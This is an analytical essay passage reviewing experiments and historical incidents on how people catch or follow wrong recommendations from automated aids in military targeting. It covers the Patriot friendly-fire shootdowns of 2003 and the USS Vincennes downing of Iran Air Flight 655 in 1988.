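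Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students, for *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and combined the results with the group's earlier work on the same task. Across the six experiments, people given detailed displays accepted correct advice more often, showed greater sensitivity and decided faster. They were also more inclined to agree with the aid, and were no more likely to catch wrong advice.

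In part of the new experiments, the students could choose their display. They chose the detailed one in only 41 percent of missions, although it appeared without delay. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected that people who asked for information would study it more carefully, but letting students choose didn't improve their decisions.

### Results from other groups

All six experiments come from one research group and use one task, mostly with students, so they can't settle the question alone. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. In one of them, participants accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Early drone experiments, such as *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming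 For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), were also promising because people used the aid more accurately without needing more time.

These gains show that a higher catch rate is possible and are a good reason to build transparent systems. But results vary. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency lowered both the catch rate and sensitivity. The 17 experiments in the review had between 10 and 176 participants each, and 12 of them used people without expertise in the task.

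According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency led to a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed, and more dependence on the automation. If a system is usually right, people who depend on it more will be more accurate even if they catch no more of its errors.

Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment may be an example. They asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that suggested which way to turn. The aid's suggestion was wrong in four of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. In an earlier experiment, students had followed a similar aid only 71 percent of the time, although it was right 87 percent of the time. In the new one, the aid also took account of the rules of navigation at sea, and the researchers told the students so in advance.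 These students followed the aid more often than the earlier group had and steered more safely. Because these were separate experiments with somewhat different aids, the explanation may not account for all of the difference.

### Adding a confidence rating

The other 67 students in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the aid had a 90 percent chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. These ratings were accurate, since with each display the aid was wrong in 5 of the 50 "highly confident" missions and 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

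Students caught 74 percent of the errors that came with a low rating but only 64 percent of those with a high one. They also rejected more of the good recommendations when the rating was low, 13 percent compared with 9 percent when it was high. Their sensitivity, or how well they could tell good recommendations from wrong ones, was about the same for both, so the rating changed only how suspicious they were. Overall, students with ratings caught no more errors than students without them.

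Adding the detailed display to the ratings didn't solve this problem. The researchers had thought a low rating might prompt students to study the graph more closely, which would have raised both the catch rate and the acceptance of good advice, but they found no sign of this.

The clinic's 87 percent is close to the students' high rating. A rating that high would probably make the analyst less likely to catch the error, even if the system's percentages were accurate on average.

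Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence ratings in their second ship experiment either. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer-detection experiment in which people who knew the AI's overall accuracy relied on it too much and performed worse.

### How well the verification theory fits

The detailed drone display seems to have met Fok and Weld's standard, because people and the aid together did a little better than either alone. The theory predicts this when an explanation makes checking easier. With the display, the students who saw no confidence ratings chose the right vehicle in about 86.5 percent of missions (0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73). The aid alone was right in 75 percent, and the same students were right 84 percent of the time in 20 practice missions without the aid. The practice came first, while students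 were still learning the task, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of adding the aid.

The theory fits the catch rate less well. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the graph in the detailed display contained a mistake that a student could find by comparing it with the map. The graph also contained a mistake in 10 percent of the missions with a correct recommendation, but that mistake was too small to change the answer. A student who rejected every recommendation with a mistake in its graph would therefore have caught every error and rejected 10 percent of the correct recommendations. The students actually rejected 9 percent of the correct recommendations but missed more than a quarter of the errors.

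With more time, they could have done even better by working out whether each mistake changed the answer. Fok and Weld anticipate this difficulty, noting that a recommendation can be right even though its explanation is wrong, so a reviewer who finds a flaw may still have to solve the whole problem herself. The analyst at the headquarters might discover that the trucks in the photograph are ambulances and still not know whether the building has a command post in its basement.

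Making an error visible is evidently not enough, because someone still has to check for it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking more directly. Participants could use a calculator to verify an aid's advice about uncrewed vehicles, but incurred a small penalty for doing so. Those with the more transparent display checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They may have treated the explanation as a substitute for checking.

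Participants in that experiment checked more, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when more money depended on the decision. This is encouraging for military use, where the stakes are far higher, but Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of incentive in their 2025 work and found no effect on the catch rate. Telling people to be careful may not help much either. In another drone experiment, reported in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust in the aid was inappropriate got a message to take their time and check the display carefully, but this didn't make them use the advice more accurately. Prompts that force people to reflect before they decide may work better.

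None of these experiments fully separates looking for an error from seeing it. The researchers know what was on the screen, but not what each participant read. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants with a reliable aid studied the detailed display less closely, but acknowledge that these participants may have read it without understanding it. Eye-tracking could help distinguish between these explanations, though the life-support experiments showed that people can look at a reading without taking it in.

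The medical results fit the theory in one respect, because highlights on an X-ray don't verify a diagnosis. But Fok and Weld also say that an explanation can help by revealing an obvious flaw in the model's reasoning, such as when a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues tested a very similar biased model, and its explanations helped little, if at all. Such a flaw is probably obvious only to someone who already knows what the highlights mean and what the model should have looked at.

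### Showing the information without a recommendation

If a recommendation makes people study the evidence less, a system could present only the evidence and let them decide. Fok and Weld mention one version in which the AI lists evidence for and against several options without choosing one.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students complete 60 missions of the drone task with recommendations, 17.5 percent of which were wrong, and 60 without. Two thirds of the students also saw the system's calculations and had to say after each mission whether the calculations were accurate.

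Students who saw the calculations judged them correctly 94 percent of the time without a recommendation and 93 percent with one, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Across all the students, they chose the right vehicle in 89 percent of missions with recommendations and 85 percent without. Showing the calculations improved students' choices only when they also had a recommendation.

The result may depend on the quality of the recommendations. Leaving out recommendations that are right more than four times out of five sacrifices a lot for one percentage point of extra scrutiny. Leaving them out might be worth it if the system were less accurate, or if its rare errors had very serious consequences. The 85 percent figure also doesn't measure how many of the aid's errors the students avoided.

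### What would verify a target

A student could calculate the correct answer to the drone missions from the map, but few military recommendations can be checked that way. Fok and Weld point out that no explanation lets a person verify a prediction that depends partly on chance or on things nobody has observed, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The same is true of an assessment that an enemy brigade will attack tomorrow, because an analyst can check whether the brigade has moved its fuel trucks forward but not whether its commander will change his mind overnight.

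The clinic is a better case because there is already a fact about what the building is. Psychologists who study groups have a related idea called demonstrability, which describes when one person with the right answer can convince the others. They have found that this can happen if four conditions hold. The group must agree on how to reason about the problem and have enough information to solve it. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In the analyst's case, the main obstacle is a lack of information. If the trace contains only the old database entry, the vehicles and the radio traffic, presenting it clearly won't prove what the building is.

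But she may be able to show that the label is doubtful, which is often easier than proving it right. One recent photograph of patients queuing outside would be a strong reason to stop.

Experiments that score people on the final answer can undervalue explanations that help them spot an AI's errors. Fok and Weld give an example with an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time. Without help, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. With good explanations, both can always tell when the AI is wrong, and they then classify the image themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake's to only 55 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

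Both catch all of the AI's errors, so Blake's lower score comes entirely from having to find the right answer afterwards. Someone reviewing targets often doesn't need to find it. The analyst can take the building off the day's list without knowing that it is a clinic.

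## Experiments with soldiers and with decisions to use force

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students, doctors or pilots, and none had to decide whether to kill anyone. Officers might do better than these participants because military training teaches people to check, or worse because it teaches them to trust the equipment they are issued. Five studies tested either military personnel or simulated decisions to use force, and their results look contradictory. In one, people gave up their own judgment about two-thirds of the time when a robot disagreed with them. In another, trainee officers took so little notice of an AI's labels that wrong labels did no measurable harm.

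### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The answer depended on a few visible features, such as the shape of the tail. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

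After most of these answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change her answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and its advice was right or wrong at random. Participants learned only that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. This is much less information than a trace would provide, because it gives no reason to think a particular aircraft is hostile.

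People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. People changed their answers most often on the human's advice when the advisers were well tested, but more often on the AI's advice when the advisers were still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI. They combined a short quiz with questions about experience and familiarity into an index of AI background. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

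These percentages include changes for the better as well as for the worse, so the people in the middle may have been more willing to accept correction. An analysis in the appendix is more useful because it covers only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. Guessing and then following random advice would, on average, give 50 percent.

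Many participants were probably guessing, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right and chance alone would have given 2.5. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, so it is hard to call them biased for accepting the AI's. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the general public was a fair substitute for military personnel because the task was simple and there was no reason to expect trained people to do it differently. A later experiment suggests that there was reason to expect a difference.

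### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer.

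The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). A separate analysis that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI gave predicted rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The two pairs of figures differ because they are percentages of different things. The 236 cadets judged 1,180 aircraft in the easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved right or wrong advice from an AI, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, which is close to the actual figure of 516. The 3.9 percent is therefore a share of all rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and there was no error to follow. The 8.3 percent is a share of only the rounds with wrong advice, which makes it the better measure of how people respond to errors.

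That doesn't mean the cadets caught the other 92 percent of the errors, because those who had already made the AI's mistake had no need to switch. A rough estimate of the catch rate is

catch rate ≈ share right at first − share who switched to the wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, the cadets caught roughly 77 − 8 = 69 percent of the AI's errors and the civilians 52 − 18 = 34 percent. (This ignores anyone who dropped a wrong answer even though the AI agreed with it. The time limit may also have made first answers worse than in practice, or experience may have made them better.)

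On these figures, the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft accounts for 25 of the 35 percentage points between the groups, and their resistance to bad advice for only 10. An army that wants its analysts to catch the software's mistakes may therefore need to keep them good at identifying buildings, whatever it teaches them about AI.

### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that rejecting correct advice was far more common than accepting wrong advice. These percentages are hard to accept as reported. For the cadets, 44.4 percent is 229 rounds, but only about 258 rounds had correct AI advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

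The count almost certainly includes people who didn't switch because their first answer already agreed with the advice. If 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations confirmed what the cadet had said. That leaves about 59 rounds in which the cadet was wrong and the AI was right. The cadet kept the wrong answer in about 30 of them.

By this estimate, the cadets ignored about half of the corrections they needed and gave up a right answer for a wrong one about 10 percent of the time. They may well have been more stubborn than gullible, like the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets. But the estimate depends heavily on how many first answers were right, which the paper does not report. A group that is right more often has fewer corrections to reject, so the similarity between 44.4 and 45.1 percent is not evidence that cadets and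 civilians were equally averse.

### What explains the cadets' results

The paper suggests that military education, including courses on AI, makes cadets better at judging when to rely on AI. The cadets did know more about AI, scoring about twice as high as civilians on the quiz, and they were more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people. The share of civilians who agreed with that claim was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

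Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. Being a cadet made a difference, but the study can't show why. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians. The cadets also answered three years later, when many more people had used AI. The comparison rests on only 20 errors by cadets.

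Another result shows how training could go wrong. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing" as for one still in training, while civilians treated the two almost the same. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' confidence was well placed. It usually would be, but in this experiment both advisers were right or wrong at random, so the well-tested one was no more accurate. Relying on claims about testing protects a reviewer only to the extent that those claims are true.

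### Shoot or hold fire

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave participants a much more lifelike task. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with role players, in which a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking on the stranger or let the clip run to its end. Their orders allowed them to fire only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

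Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, with a box around each object and its name beside it. Some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision, though what the stranger was carrying often did.

Dobos and colleagues had expected to settle an argument between optimists, who think such software will reduce mistakes, and pessimists, who fear that soldiers will follow it blindly. They point out that both sides assume soldiers will pay attention to it. Their trainees seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the software.

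Trainees did not always judge correctly by eye. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer version of one set of clips, trainees made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they usually shot the stranger who was holding a camera. Correct labels from the software could have prevented many of these mistakes if trainees had not ignored them.

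In the other set of clips, trainees answered correctly about 95 percent of the time on average. Correct labels could therefore do little to improve their accuracy, although wrong labels could still have reduced it.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. In the clips with the camera, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error was wide. Correct labels could have raised the 29 percent to about 38 percent or lowered it to about 22 percent without the result being statistically significant.

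The researchers had told the trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, and they suspect that some trainees decided to ignore all labels. That would protect a reviewer against wrong labels but also lose the help of correct ones. The researchers also suggest that people are more comfortable with their own senses than with an unfamiliar machine.

### A robot that disagreed at random

A gunner who can see a rifle needs a label less than an analyst who must infer what is happening inside a building. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people who had seen the evidence only briefly and could not look at it again.

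Participants went through a series of simulated drone flights. At each destination they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and finally they fired a missile or withdrew. The robot disagreed with their first answer in half of the 12 trials, whether or not that answer was right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

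The first experiment tested 135 students with a life-size robot that was either in the room or projected on a wall. The second tested 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| **First answers that were right** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed their answer when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
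| **Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust and think people might reasonably have worked out that the robot was faulty.

That would have been harder than it sounds. Suppose a student is right 72 percent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 percent of the time. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

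(0.8 × 0.28) / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72) ≈ 61 percent,

so changing her answer is the better bet. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so she had no direct way to correct her belief. A robot that good would have disagreed with her in four or five of the 12 trials instead of six, and few people would notice the difference. The mistake lay in believing that the robot was good in the first place. The online adults rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had no evidence of how well it performed.

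People who kept their first answer had been about 66 percent confident in it on average, compared with about 50 percent for those who changed it. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Adults who took part online changed 67.9 percent of their answers with a humanlike robot that talked to them throughout, and 65.1 percent with a plain machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box, which is much more like the software at a headquarters.

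Participants changed their answer from "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm than by bad advice to refrain. This would give the clinic some protection if the analyst had first judged it civilian herself, but she reads the label "probable command post" before forming any view.

The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real target identification, and remembering a symbol is a very different skill from interpreting a photograph. None of the participants were recruited as soldiers. But the experiment does show how much influence a machine can have on someone who is unsure and has no way to check.

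### A replica of a real targeting system

The people most like the three reviewers at the headquarters were the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part in two experiments reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, whose paper the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July, built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts about targets.

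Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI, especially when they expected high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this gap disappeared when they got more detailed information. He adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026), describes the same result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

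A reader commenting under Schneier's post says the information in the second experiment consisted of three points of source data for each strike. The reader also lists some participant characteristics associated with more approvals, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative political views. If that is right, whether a strike went ahead depended partly on who reviewed it.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any wrong recommendation, and both describe the outcome as willingness to approve strikes. On that description, the study measures acceptance, not whether people catch errors. The extra refusals may have been mistakes or may have saved lives, depending on which strikes were justified.

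For the same reason, it isn't clear that the extra detail helped. It led people to approve more of the AI's strikes and, according to the abstract, to evaluate more thoughtfully. But in the drone experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, more detailed displays also led people to accept more recommendations, without helping them catch more of the wrong ones.

The finding of no automation bias is also limited, because it only compares AI with intelligence from human analysts, and people may rely too much on both. Suppose an officer approves 95 of every 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 90 of every 100 that the AI proposes. She looks averse to the algorithm, but if 20 of the AI's 100 proposals are wrong, she has approved at least ten wrong ones, even if all ten of her refusals were correct.

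Trusting an AI less than an analyst may be rational. Calling these participants averse to AI assumes that the AI was at least as accurate as the analysts. Israeli personnel may have had reason to doubt that, given published claims about Lavender's error rate.

Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. This is a fair question given the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, though an experiment differs from a war in many other ways. For example, an officer in an experiment has no commander waiting for a list and loses nothing by refusing a strike.

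### What officers say about trust

Surveys also suggest that officers don't trust AI unconditionally. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, he showed them descriptions of AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, and varied the features at random to estimate how much each one mattered.

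Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control over it. International oversight also increased their trust. They tried to weigh harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

Lushenko's findings conflict with the others only on officers' attitudes. An officer can sincerely prefer AI under human control and still miss a wrong label when tired. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and trust in this sense is weak evidence of what the user will do when the technology fails. He also notes that leaders set norms that influence whether their subordinates adopt AI, so some apparent trust may be a wish to fit in.

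*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, collected people's written reasons after a robot or a human advised them. Many doubted the robot's moral judgment even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who took its advice gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. But people swayed by the robot could give the same reasons, so these explanations can't show how much it influenced them.

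### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Sample | Task | Could the advice be wrong? | Did people see a trace? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft, general public** | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify friendly and enemy aircraft | Yes, at random | No, only a line about testing | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| **Aircraft, cadets** | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | The same | Yes, at random | No, only a line about testing | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, civilians 18% |
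| **Remote gunner** | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Yes | No, but they saw the footage | Labels had no significant effect |
| **Drone flights** | 135 students and 423 US adults | Identify enemies, then fire or withdraw | Yes, at random | No | Changed 58% and 67% of answers when the AI disagreed |
| **Replica targeting system** | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | Apparently not | Some source data, in one experiment | Approved fewer strikes on AI intelligence, until they got more detail |

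The results differ partly because the percentages are shares of different things. The 67 percent for the drone flights is a share of the trials in which the AI disagreed, while the 18 percent for the civilians is a share of all wrong advice, including advice that matched their own mistakes. In the aircraft experiment, random advice contradicted the first answer about half the time. Counting only those rounds, the published figures imply that civilians followed the AI in roughly 28 percent of disagreements and cadets in roughly 19 percent. Both rates are still far below 58 and 67 percent, so the difference in measurement explains only part of the gap.

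People probably deferred less in some tests largely because they could see the evidence for themselves. In the drone flights, the marks had disappeared, so participants could check the robot's opinion only against an uncertain memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare visible features with a guide. The Australian trainees watched the stranger while the label was on the screen, and the label had no measurable influence.

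But seeing the evidence helps only people who can interpret it. The civilians saw the same aircraft as the cadets and did far worse, and the trainees misjudged the camera while looking at it. The clinic falls between the extremes because the analyst can look at the yard for as long as she likes, but the photograph can't show her what is happening indoors. She may feel as unsure about that as the people who tried to remember a tick.

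Warnings alone can't explain the pattern. The Australian researchers warned their trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees ignored the labels. The robot warned its partners that it was fallible, and they followed it anyway. A warning gives people a reason to look for something better to rely on, but only the trainees had an alternative, which was the footage.

Time pressure explains less of the deference than one might expect. Participants in the drone flights deferred the most, although they could deliberate for as long as they wanted. They had little time to look at the evidence, because all eight photographs went by in 5.2 seconds. Extra minutes would likewise be of little use to an analyst at the headquarters who can see only the label.

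The more realistic experiments found less deference, but the people in them also had military training, and the Australian trainees could see what they were shooting at. Because each of the five studies changed several things at once, they can't show how much realism contributed to the lower deference.

Whether people answer before or after they see the AI's answer may also matter. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people answered first, which gave them a position to defend and let them notice when the AI disagreed. The analyst at the headquarters sees the software's label first. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often she would accept a wrong label, though none of them compared the two orders.

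### The missing experiment

None of the five studies is known to have given military personnel a wrong recommendation together with a trace that could have exposed the error. The cadets and the Australian trainees got wrong advice but had no trace to check, while the Israeli personnel got source data but apparently had no errors to find. The drone experiments on transparency combined detailed displays with wrong advice, but most participants were students choosing routes for vehicles.

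These studies don't show whether an officer who could open the clinic's file and see that its date was six years old would reject the strike more often than one who saw only the label. Finding out would require testing serving analysts, lawyers and commanders, half of them with the trace, under a realistic workload and with realistic error rates. The error rates in three of the existing experiments were unrealistic, because the advice was no better than chance and no army would buy such a system.

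Such an experiment need not be very large if errors are fairly common. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30 to 50 percent, each group would have to review about 90 wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and each officer reviews 12, that takes about 75 officers per group, or 150 in all, fewer than the 236 cadets who took part at West Point. If only one in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 1,500 officers in all, which is still fewer than the number of people who were recruited for the Israeli study.

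## From doubt to a changed decision

Suppose the analyst has read the date on the clinic's database entry and now doubts the label. It is 06:14, and the aircraft take off at 07:00. She can remove the target in a few seconds if she has the authority. Otherwise, the building stays on the list until she persuades somebody who does.

The catch-rate formula used a generous guess of 85 percent for the chance of success at this stage. Suppose instead that she voices nine in ten of her doubts, that eight in ten of those reach the commander before the strike, and that he removes the target in seven in ten of the cases he hears about. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Even if she looks just as often and notices just as much, her catch rate falls from 30 percent to 18 percent.

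### Defaults and the burden of proof

An objection's timing matters most when the strike goes ahead by default, because a message left unread in the commander's inbox then has no effect. If an objection suspends the strike until he answers it, an unread message still protects the clinic, and the catch rate rises to about 24 percent. But mistaken objections also delay strikes on good targets, and on the earlier figures three in four of her objections are mistaken.

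A weapon's default can be to fire or to hold fire. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who is unsure and does nothing prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

The commander must also decide how much proof he wants, and from whom. In the earlier example, 36 percent of recommendations that relied on old entries were wrong. If he expects the analyst to show that the building is probably not a command post, she fails, because the label still has a 64 percent chance of being right. If he expects his staff to be at least 80 percent sure before they bomb anything, the same evidence is enough to take the clinic off the target list.

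### Patriot in 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. These were two of the 11 engagements by American crews, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a human-factors study for the Army. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in the same 30 days. If every flight was a chance for a mistake, the crews and their software made about one mistake per 20,000 flights. But real targets were so rare that these few mistakes made up 18 percent of their engagements.

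Those numbers were a good reason to doubt any alarm, but the Army had taught its crews not to. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated.

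The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software used very broad criteria meant to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

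The crew checked the symbol by sending an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but they got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had almost certainly lost power without warning its pilots, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of query that all coalition aircraft used. Asking anyone else was difficult. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

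The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. To the crew, though, waiting meant risking their lives on the chance that the symbol was wrong.

The British account says that the crew launched the missile, although people often cite this case as an example of a machine firing because nobody stopped it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also says that in some of the Patriot incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic" but warns that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

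The second shootdown fits the description better. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to interference between radars. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them as a precaution, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. If the officer had given no order, the launcher would not have fired.

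US Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account, in which nobody meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary said that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile, that their matching reports had made all of them more confident, and that the command centre had then ordered the launch. If so, a lone doubter would have had to contradict people in all three places.

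The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. This gave the decision to people who could see more of the sky. But as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. It would have prevented both shootdowns, and probably most of the nine successful interceptions as well. (Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.)

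Similar accidents still happen. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, whose crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported four days later that most observers suspected a Patriot, while other sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Neither government had yet explained what happened.

### The Vincennes in 1988

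On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's tapes with the crew's testimony and reconstructed the seven-minute flight.

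1. **06:47.** The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also uses, and appears on the ship's radar.
2. **06:50.** An operator queries its transponder and gets a code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters. He has left the query aimed at the airport, so he has probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He reports a possible F-14, and a colleague adds that label to the large screen.
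3. **06:51.** The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees, but tells the crew to warn it first. One officer jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raises his hand to acknowledge this.
4. **06:52.** The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark, and the captain holds his fire.
5. **06:53.** An operator begins to report, around the end of this minute, that the aircraft is descending towards the ship. The tapes show it climbing.
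6. **06:54.** The captain turns the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

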